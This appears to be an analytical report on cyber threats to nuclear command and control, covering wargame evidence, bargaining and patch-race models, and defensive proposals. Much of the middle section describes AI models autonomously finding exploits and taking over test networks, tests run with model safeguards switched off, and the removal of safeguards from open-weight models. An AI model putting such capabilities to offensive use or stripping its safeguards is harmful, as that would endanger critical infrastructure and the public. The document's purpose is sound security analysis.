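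An intruder can also spread a false warning without touching the command system. Fake nuclear warnings appeared on public alert apps in Ukraine and Russia after hackers broke into them, according to The National's *Fake alerts warn of nuclear attack after Ukraine and Russian systems hacked* (2026). Officers would not launch missiles because of these civilian apps, but one of the five crisis scenarios in Lin's *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise* involves leaders who follow social media alongside their intelligence briefings. He worries that short, emotional messages without context would push people under stress towards quick, intuitive decisions. An adviser who insists on knowing where a report came from is the check against this.

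### Blocked orders and false orders

The best public example of a blocked link is the 2010 accident in Wyoming that cut launch crews off from 50 missiles for an hour. The crews knew they had lost contact, and the president could still have used other missiles, submarines and bombers.

The same failure would do more harm in a crisis. The president might order a limited strike, hear nothing back, and not know which crews had received the order. Repeating the order through other forces could produce a larger strike than intended, while waiting could let the enemy destroy the missiles. The main safeguards are alternative routes for sending the order and reports from crews confirming what they have received. An attacker who blocked those reports could make the president think a delivered order had been lost.

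A false launch order would have to get past more than one person, because crews check the codes and no one can launch a missile alone. Lindsay (2019) also doubts the motive, writing in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* that an unauthorized launch requires strong assumptions about why anybody would want to start a nuclear war that the country's own leader wants to avoid. The motive for forging an order to stand down or turn back is easier to explain, since an enemy would benefit directly.

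*Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) distinguishes safeguards that verify that an order is genuine from those that check whether it is sound. Codes can verify an order, but they can't stop a genuine order based on a forged warning. Checking whether an order is sound requires another person's consent, or subordinates who will refuse it on narrow grounds such as illegality. Leaders often resist this kind of safeguard because it constrains them.

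### Lost confidence in one's own forces

In another of Lin's scenarios, one state hides malicious software in some of its rival's missiles or aircraft. During a crisis, it tells the rival about the software, gives enough clues for the rival to find a few examples, and then says there are many more.

Suppose an attacker claims to have altered 200 of a rival's missiles, and the rival's engineers find tampering in two. The rival can't tell whether the claim is a bluff, and inspecting every missile could take months. Its leaders might back down, but they might also put more forces on alert, let local commanders launch without further orders (*predelegation*), or strike while they think some weapons still work. Having several kinds of weapons with few common parts helps limit the doubt, because tampering in one kind is little evidence of tampering in the others. Someone also has to tell the leaders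 which weapons the evidence casts doubt on.

Lindsay does not think a "use it or lose it" launch would be strictly rational. If a state expects retaliation and has just learned its position is worse than it thought, it has more reason to negotiate. But leaders may panic. Schneider also warns that even a small manipulation of data could make operators distrust all the system's output, particularly when they don't understand the algorithms that process the data.

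Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, argues that STRATCOM's methods for estimating the reliability of its weapons and command procedures may give commanders false confidence that strikes will go as planned. If so, an attacker's demonstration would shock them more.

### Why spying looks like an attack

States have good reasons to spy on each other's command systems, and spies get in the same way saboteurs do. Lin explains that the two kinds of intrusion differ only in the payload, which the defender may not see until it runs. The Stuxnet malware began as reconnaissance, and an intruder who is copying maintenance records could likewise use the same access later to disable a launch centre.

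Political scientists call this the *cybersecurity dilemma*. A government might enter a rival's system solely to confirm that the rival can retaliate, which could reassure both sides. But a rival that finds the intrusion can't rule out sabotage and assumes the worst. In peacetime it would probably remove the malware and trust the other government less. In a crisis it might conclude that a first strike was coming. An adviser could counter that conclusion by explaining how little the discovery proves, but couldn't honestly promise that the intrusion is harmless. Lin's scenario for shared nuclear and conventional systems has the same difficulty.

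An intrusion that nobody finds can be dangerous too. Normally, a state that gains a military advantage can reveal it to get a better settlement. But a state with secret access to its rival's command system can't reveal that access without helping the rival close it. Lindsay calls this the *cyber commitment problem* and considers it the most dangerous of the 21 routes to nuclear escalation that he lists. It is the only one in which leaders on both sides could reason correctly from what they know and still end up at war.

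A simple bargaining model illustrates how a secret intrusion could prevent a settlement. Suppose two states are dividing territory worth 100 points. Each has an even chance of winning a war for all of it, and each would lose 10 points in the fighting. Each therefore expects 50 − 10 = 40 points from war and would accept any settlement that gives it at least that much. Now suppose one state secretly gets into the other's command system and believes that this raises its chance of winning to 80 percent. It will accept no less than 80 − 10 = 70 points. The other state, unaware of the intrusion, still wants at least 40. Together they want at least 110 points, so no division of the 100 satisfies both. If the second state knew about the intrusion and agreed that its own chance of winning was only 20 percent, it would accept as little as 20 − 10 = 10 points, and a deal would be possible again.

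A loss of 10 points is far too low for a nuclear war. If each side would lose 60 points by fighting, the state with the secret access would settle for 20 and its rival would take almost anything, so the two could still reach a deal even if the secret advantage were large. The access becomes dangerous when its owner believes it would stop the rival from firing back, because the owner then expects to lose much less in a war. How often leaders would believe this depends partly on human behaviour, which researchers have tried to study with wargames.

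### What players did with a secret advantage

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes a wargame played by 580 people in 115 teams at venues including universities, military colleges and a nuclear laboratory. About 71 percent of the players were American. Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first crisis, the neighbour seized a contested region. In the second, which 97 teams played, the neighbour invaded, mobilized its nuclear forces and considered using them first.

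The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four situations. Some teams had an *exploit*, a way to cut off the neighbour's ability to launch nuclear weapons. Some had a *vulnerability*, meaning they learned that the neighbour had an exploit against them. Others had both or neither. The researchers described the exploit and the vulnerability in nearly identical terms, as an attack that had a high probability of success and would work for an unknown length of time.

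| What the team had | Nuclear alert, first crisis | Used its exploit, second crisis | Used nuclear weapons, second crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | – | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | – | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis, and only 9 percent did in the second, all of them teams with an exploit. Many analysts had instead expected vulnerable teams to strike first out of fear. The exploit made players bolder. Of the 43 teams whose written plans for the second crisis included attacks on the neighbour's nuclear forces, 39 relied on a cyberattack, and 19 of those combined it with other means such as air strikes. Just over 30 percent of the teams without an exploit still included one in their plans.

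The difference between 21 and 11 percent is only two or three teams, so it may well be chance. The difference between teams with an exploit and teams without one is less likely to be chance. About half the teams had an exploit, and if having one made no difference, the probability that every team using nuclear weapons would come from that half is below 1 percent.

The vulnerable teams' restraint is less reassuring than it looks, because they were told in the game that the neighbour could probably stop their weapons from launching, which is a reason not to order a launch. One team with both an exploit and a vulnerability also gave lower-level commanders the authority to retaliate after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system, and other vulnerable teams planned to automate retaliation. These plans make a blocked order less likely to prevent retaliation, but they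 remove some of the people who could stop a launch based on a false warning.

Most players were not national leaders, each session lasted about three hours, and no opposing team responded to their moves. The researchers deliberately made the exploit unrealistically powerful to see whether even an extreme cyberattack would change behaviour. The exploit could only block launches, so the game provides little evidence about false warnings or corrupted data, which Schneider now considers the greater danger. In her 2026 review, she adds that people have so far been very cautious about nuclear false alarms, especially when they suspect a cyber vulnerability.

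Other games give mixed evidence on whether cyber operations can be deterred. In Tantalus, a wargame that did not involve nuclear command systems, threats deterred cyber operations as effectively as they deterred conventional attacks, according to War on the Rocks. In the game by Schneider and colleagues, some teams seemed less willing to use their exploit when they were vulnerable to the same attack, but only in the first of two crises. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* calls for more experimental wargames on AI in nuclear decisions. It mentions a tabletop exercise on AI in nuclear command by the Institute for Security and Technology, but that exercise was not specifically an experiment.

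### How hard it would be to get such an advantage

The players received their exploit on a sheet of paper, but in Lindsay's account a government would have to spend years getting one. It would need detailed intelligence on the system, specialists who understood the equipment, rehearsals good enough to convince its own commanders, and some idea of how the victim's staff would respond when the system failed. It would also need to keep monitoring the system, because an update or a change of routine could close the way in without the attacker noticing. Stuxnet took years to prepare, and it targeted an enrichment plant rather than a working nuclear force.

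Lindsay wrote in 2019, before AI could do much of this work, but some of the obstacles don't involve code. A government can't hold a full rehearsal on its rival's real command system. War also changes that system as equipment breaks and staff switch to reserve procedures, so an exploit that worked in peacetime may fail within hours.

If reliable exploits are rare, the wargame result is more worrying in one respect. The players readily trusted their exploit, even though its description stressed how uncertain it was, and a real leader who did the same would probably be wrong. That leader might order air strikes on the enemy's missiles, expecting a cyberattack to prevent retaliation, and find that it hadn't. The most useful check would be an officer who could tell the leader, before the strikes, how the exploit might fail.

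The difficulty rules out most attackers. Lindsay expects the most likely intruders to be other nuclear powers, which have the intelligence services to try and the weapons to protect themselves if the attempt fails. He sees the greatest danger when a state with strong cyber forces, such as the United States, confronts one with a small arsenal and weak defences, such as North Korea. He rates all his scenarios as very unlikely, and points out that hundreds if not thousands of false alarms have not led to a launch. That record is good evidence that the checks handle accidents well, though it doesn't show how they would handle a deliberate attempt to defeat them.

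### Less time for every check

Every check described here takes time, and a president may have very little. *Blair on Hair Trigger Alert* (Lewis, 2007) quotes Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, who put missile flight times at 12 to 30 minutes and called the resulting procedure "going to war by checklist". Lewis doubted that the phrase "hair trigger" was helpful, but agreed it was right to worry about how the command system would perform under great stress.

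The six minutes officers needed in 1979 would be half of a 12-minute flight. The alarm of June 3, 1980 lasted as long as the longest flight on Blair's list. Officers may have doubted it well before it ended, but in a crisis they would have had more reason to believe it.

Suppose each check takes four minutes and catches 90 percent of false warnings. Officers can make three checks in twelve minutes, so one false warning in 1,000 gets through. If an intruder delays the data by eight minutes, the officers have time for only one check, and one false warning in ten gets through.

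The other outcomes get worse in the same way. A one-hour break in communications might not matter much in a war that lasts for days, but it is longer than an incoming missile's flight. Crews who receive a strange order have less time to question it. Engineers could spend several months investigating a claim that someone has sabotaged the missiles, but in a crisis a president has to believe or reject it within minutes.

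Lin therefore thinks that waiting may be the wisest choice when the stakes are high, since later information may expose a mistake. But waiting helps only if that information comes from a source the intruder hasn't reached. If all three checks in the example read the same corrupted database, twelve minutes of checking are no better than four. A telephone call to a radar station might help more, as long as the officer on duty is looking at the radar's own output and not at a copy of the command centre's picture.

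## How AI-enabled attacks change the risk

Getting into a nuclear command system has been hard partly because finding flaws in unfamiliar software took skilled people months or years. AI models now do much of this work in hours, at a cost a small company could afford. To issue a launch order, an attacker would still need a route to the equipment and would have to deceive the people who operate it. But some of the system's protections worked only because attacks took so much effort, and those are now weaker.

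### What the models can do

An attacker has to find a flaw (*discovery*) and then work out how to use it (*exploit development*), for example to crash or take control of a program. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that an attacker can use before the defender has a fix.

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave selected organizations access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, so that they could repair their software before similar models became common. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how the researchers tested the model. They put a program and its source code on a computer with no internet connection and gave the model a one-paragraph instruction to look for a vulnerability. The model read the code, identified possible flaws, ran the program to check them, and wrote a report. To keep hundreds of copies from all finding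 the same flaw, the researchers gave each copy a different file, starting with the files the model had rated most likely to contain flaws. Another copy then checked whether each reported flaw was real and important.

One of the targets was OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security, whose developers have reviewed its code for decades. About a thousand runs cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw, since fixed, that let an attacker crash OpenBSD machines over a network. A crash at the wrong moment in a command post could block an order, even though the flaw didn't give an attacker control of the machine.

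Stable code may lose vulnerabilities as it ages, but the OpenBSD flaw shows that this process can remain far from complete even under careful review. Another flaw, in the video program FFmpeg, is more directly relevant to added functions. A programmer made a mistake in 2003 that was harmless until 2010, when others reorganized the code around it and turned it into a vulnerability. Reviewers and automated tests then missed the vulnerability for 16 years. Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to exploit. Someone who checked only the changed lines in 2010 could easily have overlooked it, because it also depended on the 2003 mistake.

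The clearest advance was in exploit development. Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, had found flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs programs from websites, but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when the researchers repeated the experiment. In a broader test, they ran models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst result on a five-step scale, from a simple crash to complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 got as far as the third step, and only once, while Mythos Preview reached the fifth step on ten fully patched targets. Most of this well-tested software withstood a single attempt, but an attacker can make many attempts and may need only one to succeed.

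Anthropic has an interest in making its models look powerful, so an outside assessment is useful. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploit development, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the index's trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of three to 13 months. Its June successor, Claude Mythos 5, was modestly better. It succeeded 36.7 percent of the time on one test of complete cyber operations, compared with 29.2 percent for Mythos Preview.

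Epoch AI is less sure that Mythos Preview is much better than earlier models at discovering vulnerabilities. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organizations was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. The best evidence for that possibility comes from curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, which its maintainers had reportedly already checked with several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw there and raised four false alarms.

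The curl result is encouraging for defenders. A model found dozens of flaws in OpenBSD despite decades of human review, but the new model found almost none in curl, which AI tools had already searched. The programs differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive, but repeated searching with AI seems to remove flaws that years of human review miss.

### From single flaws to whole networks

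Breaking into a network takes a long series of steps, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested whether AI models can carry them out alone. Its researchers estimated how long an expert would need for each of a set of hacking tasks, then found the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives two estimates of how quickly that length doubles: every eight months as of November 2025, and every 4.7 months as of February 2026. The length would nearly triple in a year at the slower rate and grow nearly sixfold at the faster one.

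Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. In every attempt, Mythos Preview completed all six of the tasks that take an expert more than eight hours, so the test could no longer measure its limit. It also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in six of ten attempts. But that network was small and undefended, and the model started with a foothold inside it and was not penalized for setting off alarms.

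AISI therefore built a harder network, called Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that both OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every run that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168, while GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes.

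The model succeeded twelve times in a row, but it may not always succeed. A model with a true success rate of 78 percent would have such a run about one time in twenty, though a 78 percent success rate would still be enough for an attacker. According to AISI, the models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier networks. An attacker facing unusual equipment would need those abilities, because ready-made hacking tools probably wouldn't work on it.

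AISI switched off the safeguards that normally stop these models from helping hackers, so an ordinary customer could not simply repeat the attack. A nuclear-armed state might bypass the safeguards, steal a model or develop its own. Others may only have to wait for open-weight models, which anyone can download and whose safeguards users can remove. In 2025, open-weight models lagged the best closed models by six to ten months in AISI's tests, and later tests showed a narrower gap. At a lag of six to ten months, open-weight models would match the abilities of April's Mythos Preview between October 2026 and February 2027. However, AISI warns that its finding doesn't show whether they will match the most recent jumps in ability.

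In *Anthropic's Nuclear Bomb*, Krishnan (2026) draws on a six-month study of Chinese state-sponsored campaigns against American infrastructure to argue that state-level hacking is becoming easier for everyone else. This weakens Lindsay's 2019 expectation that the most likely intruders are other nuclear powers, although few of the groups that gain this ability could also obtain stolen design documents or get an agent inside a supplier.

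These tests are evidence about ordinary modern software and company networks. None of them involved nuclear command equipment, so whether the results apply to NC3 depends on how it differs from those systems.

### The old system's protections, one by one

Carlini and colleagues distinguish defences that make an attack tedious from defences that make it impossible without a further flaw or key. They expect defences that rely on tedium to weaken considerably, because a model can work through dull steps quickly and in many copies at once. Layered hard barriers held up better in their tests. The model Mythos Preview found flaws in Linux that an attacker could trigger remotely, but several thousand scans did not produce a working remote attack. When it already had an ordinary user's account on a Linux machine, however, it repeatedly combined two to four flaws to gain full control.

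Obscurity mostly protects a system by making attacks tedious. For example, a supplier can withhold the source code and deliver only the finished program. Experts have long been able to reconstruct source code from a program's machine instructions, but slowly. Mythos Preview can produce plausible source code from a finished program, search it for flaws and check them against the original program. Carlini and colleagues used this method to find vulnerabilities in browsers, operating systems and smartphone software whose source code is not public.

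With AI, an attacker can learn more from a stolen copy of a program than before. The copy might come from a contractor's network, a discarded terminal or an intercepted update. Keeping the source code secret does little good once the program itself has leaked, so defenders have to protect every copy as carefully as the source code.

Old NC3 equipment is also obscure because few people still understand a 1970s computer such as the IBM Series/1, and AI models were presumably trained on much less code for it than for Linux or Firefox. AI might overcome this by using the old manuals, but there is no public test of it. The replacement equipment will use modern processors and some familiar commercial software, and there is ample evidence that AI can find flaws in such software. Modernization could therefore remove whatever protection the old machines' obscurity gave, just as AI gets better at attacking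 their replacements.

Encryption has been a hard barrier for attackers. RSA, a common method, relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. A key's owner publishes the product of two secret prime numbers, and anyone who recovered the primes could forge the owner's digital signature. A forged signature could make a malicious update look as if it came from the supplier. In *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, Kovacs (2026) reports that in November AI agents working with cryptographers found cheaper ways to forge signatures and to factor keys. Both methods apply to 1,024-bit keys (about 309 decimal digits). Keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. Specialists already considered 1,024-bit keys obsolete, but obsolete keys tend to remain in equipment that nobody has updated for decades.

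Quantum computers may one day break RSA by factoring large numbers easily, so governments are moving to *post-quantum cryptography*, which relies on different mathematical problems. Some of these involve lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that Anthropic published theoretical research in which a powerful model found possible ways to attack lattice methods. The company said that this had no practical consequences for today's systems but lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. According to Associated Press' *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses* (2026), unreleased models from both companies separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics used to encrypt information online.

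These results don't mean that AI can read encrypted launch orders. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) reports that experts agreed there is no evidence AI has cracked modern encryption. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, examined Anthropic's results and remains confident in its post-quantum standards. On December 2, the NSA, which protects classified US networks, and two other federal offices acknowledged discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use" but saw no immediate and widespread threat to it.

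The NSA nevertheless urged the owners of the most sensitive classified and military networks to immediately speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption. Matishak and Martin write that adversaries already collect encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. A launch order from an exercise years ago would be of little use to them, but old war plans or submarine patrol records might be useful. The NSA also warned that equipment bought without the new encryption could later need costly hardware replacement. A command satellite might have to be replaced entirely.

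If human mathematicians or AI systems can find weaknesses in an encryption method during a system's service life, designers have good reason to make the method replaceable. But a function for replacing it also adds code, and an attacker who gained control of that function could install a weak method. Leaving the function out would be riskier for a satellite than for a launch centre, where a technician can replace the encryption device.

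Isolation still stops most of what the models did in these tests. GPT-6.2 Astra could run an experiment on a network, look at the result and try again for 15 hours, which it could not do across an air gap. The strongest models run in data centres, so malware on an isolated machine can't connect to one and has to carry its instructions with it, as Stuxnet did. AI could help an attacker write those instructions and prepare for more contingencies. The malware might also include a small model that could run on a modern workstation, though not on a computer from the 1970s. AI can't physically bring an infected device into a facility, but it could make tampering with a supplier's software easier.

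**Secret designs** leave an attacker without a copy of the system to practise on. Carlini and colleagues ran each program as often as they liked, and a crash did no harm. Someone attacking a command system from inside would often have to guess how it responds, and each wrong guess might alert an operator. An attacker with enough stolen documents could use AI to help build a replica for rehearsals, but the replica would still be wrong wherever the documents were, for example if a cable had been moved and nobody recorded it.

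Human checks, such as a second officer's consent or a telephone call to a radar station, mostly work as before. But AI can imitate voices, so an officer who calls the station needs a line that an intruder can't redirect and a way to confirm who answered.

No public evidence shows an AI-enabled breach of any country's NC3. This is only mildly reassuring, because a successful intruder would keep quiet, and a government that discovered the breach probably would too. But the public tests don't suggest that such a breach must have happened. They show that AI has removed much of the labour from an attack, though attackers still need access, secret information and deception.

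### A race between discovery and repair

A simple calculation shows why faster searching for flaws changes the balance between attackers and defenders if repairs stay slow, even though defenders can use the same models.

Suppose a program contains one flaw that nobody has found. Attackers look for it and would find it at an average rate of *a* times a year, while defenders would find it at a rate of *d*. Once the defenders find it, they need a time *T* to write, test, approve and install a fix. The attackers fail only if the defenders find the flaw first, which has a probability of *d*/(*a* + *d*), and the attackers then also miss it throughout the repair, which has a probability of e^(−*aT*). The chance that attackers find the flaw before the fix is in place is therefore

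1 − [*d*/(*a* + *d*)]e^(−*aT*).

In an example with invented figures, attackers would need 20 years on average to find the flaw (*a* = 0.05), defenders would need five (*d* = 0.2), and a fix would take one year. The defenders find the flaw first 80 percent of the time, and the attackers then fail to find it during the repair 95 percent of the time. Multiplying these gives a 76 percent chance that the flaw is fixed before the attackers find it, and a 24 percent chance that they find it in time. The table shows how the attackers' chance changes with the two rates.

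| Invented case | *a* per year | *d* per year | *T* | Chance that attackers find the flaw in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow searches | 0.05 | 0.2 | 1 year | 24% |
| Both searches ten times faster | 0.5 | 2 | 1 year | 51% |
| Both searches and the repair ten times faster | 0.5 | 2 | 5 weeks | 24% |
| Only the attackers ten times faster | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 year | 83% |
| Only the defenders ten times faster | 0.05 | 2 | 1 year | 7% |

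When both searches speed up tenfold, the defenders still find the flaw first 80 percent of the time. The risk rises because the repair still takes a year, and the attackers' chance of finding the flaw during that year goes from 5 percent to 39 percent. To bring the overall risk back to 24 percent, the defenders would have to finish the repair in about five weeks. Even an instant repair would leave a 20 percent risk, because the attackers would still sometimes find the flaw first.

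The calculation assumes that both sides search independently and at constant rates, that anyone who finds the flaw can use it, and that the repair works and adds no new flaw. It also assumes that attackers have the code. If there is only a 10 percent chance that they get a copy, the 51 percent falls to about 5 percent. Successfully keeping the code from attackers can therefore matter more than all the speed gains in the table. If both sides use similar models, their searches won't be independent, and the side that runs a model first may find most of the flaws the other would have found.

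Nuclear systems do worst on repair time. On the day AISI published its results, the NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The NCSC wants organizations to expose less to the internet and install fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). NC3 is already less exposed to the internet than almost any other system. But its operators can't easily install fixes that quickly, because a changed nuclear system has to pass *recertification*, the testing and approval required before it returns to service. Governments don't seem to publish how long recertification takes, but testing a patch could take months even for the ordinary American weapons that GAO reviewed.

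Recertification is slow because a hasty fix could stop a launch centre from receiving a real order, or disable a safeguard against a false one. If approval takes a year, cutting it to five weeks by skipping tests might well add more risk than it removes. Shortening it safely would require better tests, smaller programs that engineers can test more quickly, or perhaps AI that writes proofs that a repair meets its specification.

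Faster discovery of vulnerabilities can also make repair slower. When Carlini and colleagues wrote in April, maintainers of the affected programs had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. Part of the delay was deliberate, because human experts checked the serious reports before sending them to maintainers. The experts gave the same severity rating as the model in 89 percent of 198 cases, so most of the reports they checked were worth a maintainer's attention.

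A nuclear programme could face the same queue. Suppose AI finds 20 flaws in a command system within a few months, and the approval office can recertify four fixes a year. The last fix would then wait five years, and at the faster search rates attackers would have a 93 percent chance of finding that flaw before it was repaired. Approving many fixes together would help a great deal, but one faulty fix would then hold up the rest. Each function that needs maintenance adds flaws to the queue and lengthens the tests for every fix, because testers have to check that the fix hasn't disturbed the other functions.

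Public fixes for commercial components can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux vulnerabilities. It picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of those. Suppose, again with invented figures, that attackers take a month on average to work out a flaw from a public fix. With the slow search rates from the table, they have a 36 percent chance of success overall if a command system installs the fix within a week, and are almost certain to succeed if it takes a year. They would still need a way to reach the system. A familiar commercial program may come with excellent fixes, but a nuclear programme is badly placed to install each one before attackers work out the flaw.

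### How long a stolen advantage lasts

The risk depends on when attackers have a usable flaw, as well as on whether they ever find one. An intruder who wants to copy war plans needs to get in only once, but one who wants to block an order during a crisis needs a flaw that still works that day, and the date of a crisis is seldom known in advance.

In the same model, when attackers and defenders both search slowly, attackers know about an unfixed flaw for an average of about 15 months, counting zero if they never find it. When both search ten times faster, the average falls to less than six months, even though the chance that attackers find the flaw rises from 24 to 51 percent. The average falls because fast defenders soon find the flaw too, and attackers then keep their advantage only until the repair is complete.

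If added functions bring one such flaw a year, attackers would have about 1.2 usable flaws at any given time with slow searches and about 0.5 with fast ones. Adding functions twice as quickly would double either number. The benefit of fast searches disappears if the repair queue grows. With fast searches and a five-year wait for each fix, attackers could use a flaw for longer, about three and a half years on average.

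AI could make lasting secret access harder to keep by helping defenders find the flaws that allow it. That would reduce the danger that a state goes to war because of an advantage it can't reveal, but it could also push a state with such access to act before the flaw is found. Repairing the flaw doesn't necessarily remove what an intruder has already planted, such as malicious software left in a maintenance database during a week of access.

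### Who gains in the end

Thomas Fraise, a political scientist who studies nuclear weapons, argued in The Conversation in May 2026 that nuclear deterrence is now a bet that nobody has discovered the flaws in command systems. A government can't show that its command system has no exploitable flaw, so it can only hope that no adversary has found one. AI models such as Mythos Preview make that hope less reasonable.

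Since governments first put computers into nuclear command, they have accepted the risk that attackers would find and use a flaw in them, and AI has changed that risk. An attacker who finds a flaw still has to reach it, and stopping one launch centre wouldn't stop retaliation. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy calls second-strike capability, the capacity to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating strike, the central pillar of deterrence. To remove that capability, an attacker would need working flaws in the links to missiles, submarines and bombers at the same time. If attackers had a usable flaw in each link half the time, independently of the others, they would have flaws in all three at once an eighth of the time. Shared software would raise that figure, possibly to one half if all three links had the same flaw.

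Fraise's argument is strongest on what leaders can know. The rates at which flaws are discovered and repaired are not public, and a government can't observe its adversary's rates at all. A president can no longer sensibly assume that a flaw nobody has noticed for 27 years is effectively absent. A leader who loses confidence in the system may act on that doubt even if no intruder has got in.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, thinks defenders have recently held an advantage, though it may not last. Defenders own the source code, can search it before anyone else sees it, and are free to change it. Carlini and colleagues expect these advantages to put defenders ahead eventually, as happened with *fuzzers*, programs that feed software huge numbers of random inputs to find crashes. Fuzzers helped attackers at first and are now a standard tool for securing open-source software.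 But they think the transition may be "tumultuous", and that attackers could gain in the short term if AI companies release their models carelessly.

The comparison with fuzzers is reasonable for a browser, whose developers can release a fix overnight, but weaker for a command system. Finding a flaw with AI helps the defender only if someone then fixes it, and NC3 programmes may have to go through the transition with slower fixes than anyone else.

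Unlike browser developers, defenders of nuclear systems can keep their code to themselves for a long time. If they search it for two years before attackers get a copy, at the fast search rates in the table and with a one-year repair time, the attackers' chance falls from 51 percent to about 3 percent. At the slow search rates, the same head start leaves attackers a 16 percent chance, so AI makes an early search much more valuable. The best time to use AI to search nuclear command and control software is therefore before it enters service, and defenders should repeat the search with the strongest models each time those models improve.

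To find flaws before attackers do, the Pentagon and its contractors need to run AI models on classified code, inside a network that doesn't leak the results. A complete list of unrepaired flaws in a nuclear command system would be among the most valuable documents a spy could steal. The defenders' head start also applies only to the version of the code they searched. If programmers later add a function, defenders need to search again before the system returns to service, both for flaws in the new code and for old flaws that it makes exploitable.

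## Proposals to limit what the system does

Engineers do not have to search for flaws in a function they leave out, or repair or recertify it. Richard Danzig, the former secretary of the Navy, proposed leaving functions out in July 2014, in the report behind his later talk on "poisoned fruit". He advised the government to presume that its critical digital systems are vulnerable, and to "forsake some efficiencies, speed or capabilities" to make them safer. He called this a strategy of abnegation, or self-denial. A critical system's digital equipment should do no more than its core mission requires, according to FCW's *Former Navy secretary calls for minimalist approach to IT security* (2014).

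Danzig uses the office printer as an example. Besides printing, it may fax, scan and communicate with other devices over connections its owner doesn't know about. According to NYU's *Richard Danzig of the Rand Corp. Delivers the Fifth Sloan Foundation Lecture*, he asked why printers have memory when most people only print with them. A printer with memory can keep copies of documents that an intruder could steal. A nuclear planning office that buys an ordinary printer gets these functions even if it doesn't need them, so abnegation means removing functions from purchased equipment as well as ordering fewer.

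Danzig also offered a standard for how much insecurity is too much. Under this standard, quoted in Roll Call, weak computer systems must never make the government "unwilling to make a decision" that is vital to national security, or prevent it from carrying one out. "Unwilling" covers a president who has stopped trusting the missiles after a rival claims to have sabotaged them, even if every missile still works. The standard identifies the failures that matter most, but not which functions to cut to prevent them.

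Danzig (2015) expects intruders to get in anyway, so *Why Digital Systems Weaken Resilience and 6 Steps to Offset That* recommends analogue devices and people as some of the safeguards, outside the digital path. An analogue device, such as a needle moved directly by an electric current, has no software to corrupt. In *Danzig*, an interview by Walsh (2015), he said such a device should at least let operators see what is happening, so that an attacker can't control both the system and their view of it. Stuxnet controlled both at Natanz, playing operators recordings of normal readings while it damaged the centrifuges. A gauge wired straight to a centrifuge would have shown its real speed. In a missile launch centre, a simple meter could show whether any signal was arriving on the line from the command post.

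Danzig's example of a person in the path is a system that issues new passwords automatically but requires someone to review the requests if ten times the usual number arrive. A targeting database could have the same kind of rule. If planners normally change five targets a day and the computer tries to change fifty, an officer would have to approve the changes. A patient attacker could still change four a day without triggering a review, so the rule limits how fast the damage spreads but doesn't prevent it.

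Danzig told Walsh that analogue equipment will not stop break-ins, that he wouldn't generally prescribe it for protecting confidential communications, and that a committed attacker with enough resources can get around it. He proposed testing the approach on one or two real systems, such as a Navy ship designed to have fewer vulnerabilities, and drawing general principles from the results.

### Keeping what already exists

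Geer makes a related argument about cost. Society has already paid for the non-digital mechanisms it still has, and keeping them is fairly cheap. He thinks no government could raise enough money to rebuild them once they have decayed. He compares them to theatre exits, which let the audience escape a fire and miss only the rest of the play. He wants an "accessible, continuously exercised analog option", and he supported a 2017 Senate bill on running the most critical infrastructure by analogue, disconnected means.

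Geer wrote about society in general, with cash as his main example, but his argument applies well to the hardwired lines that the Pentagon wants to replace with an internet-style network. If engineers remove the lines and the network proves insecure, nobody could lay new lines during a crisis.

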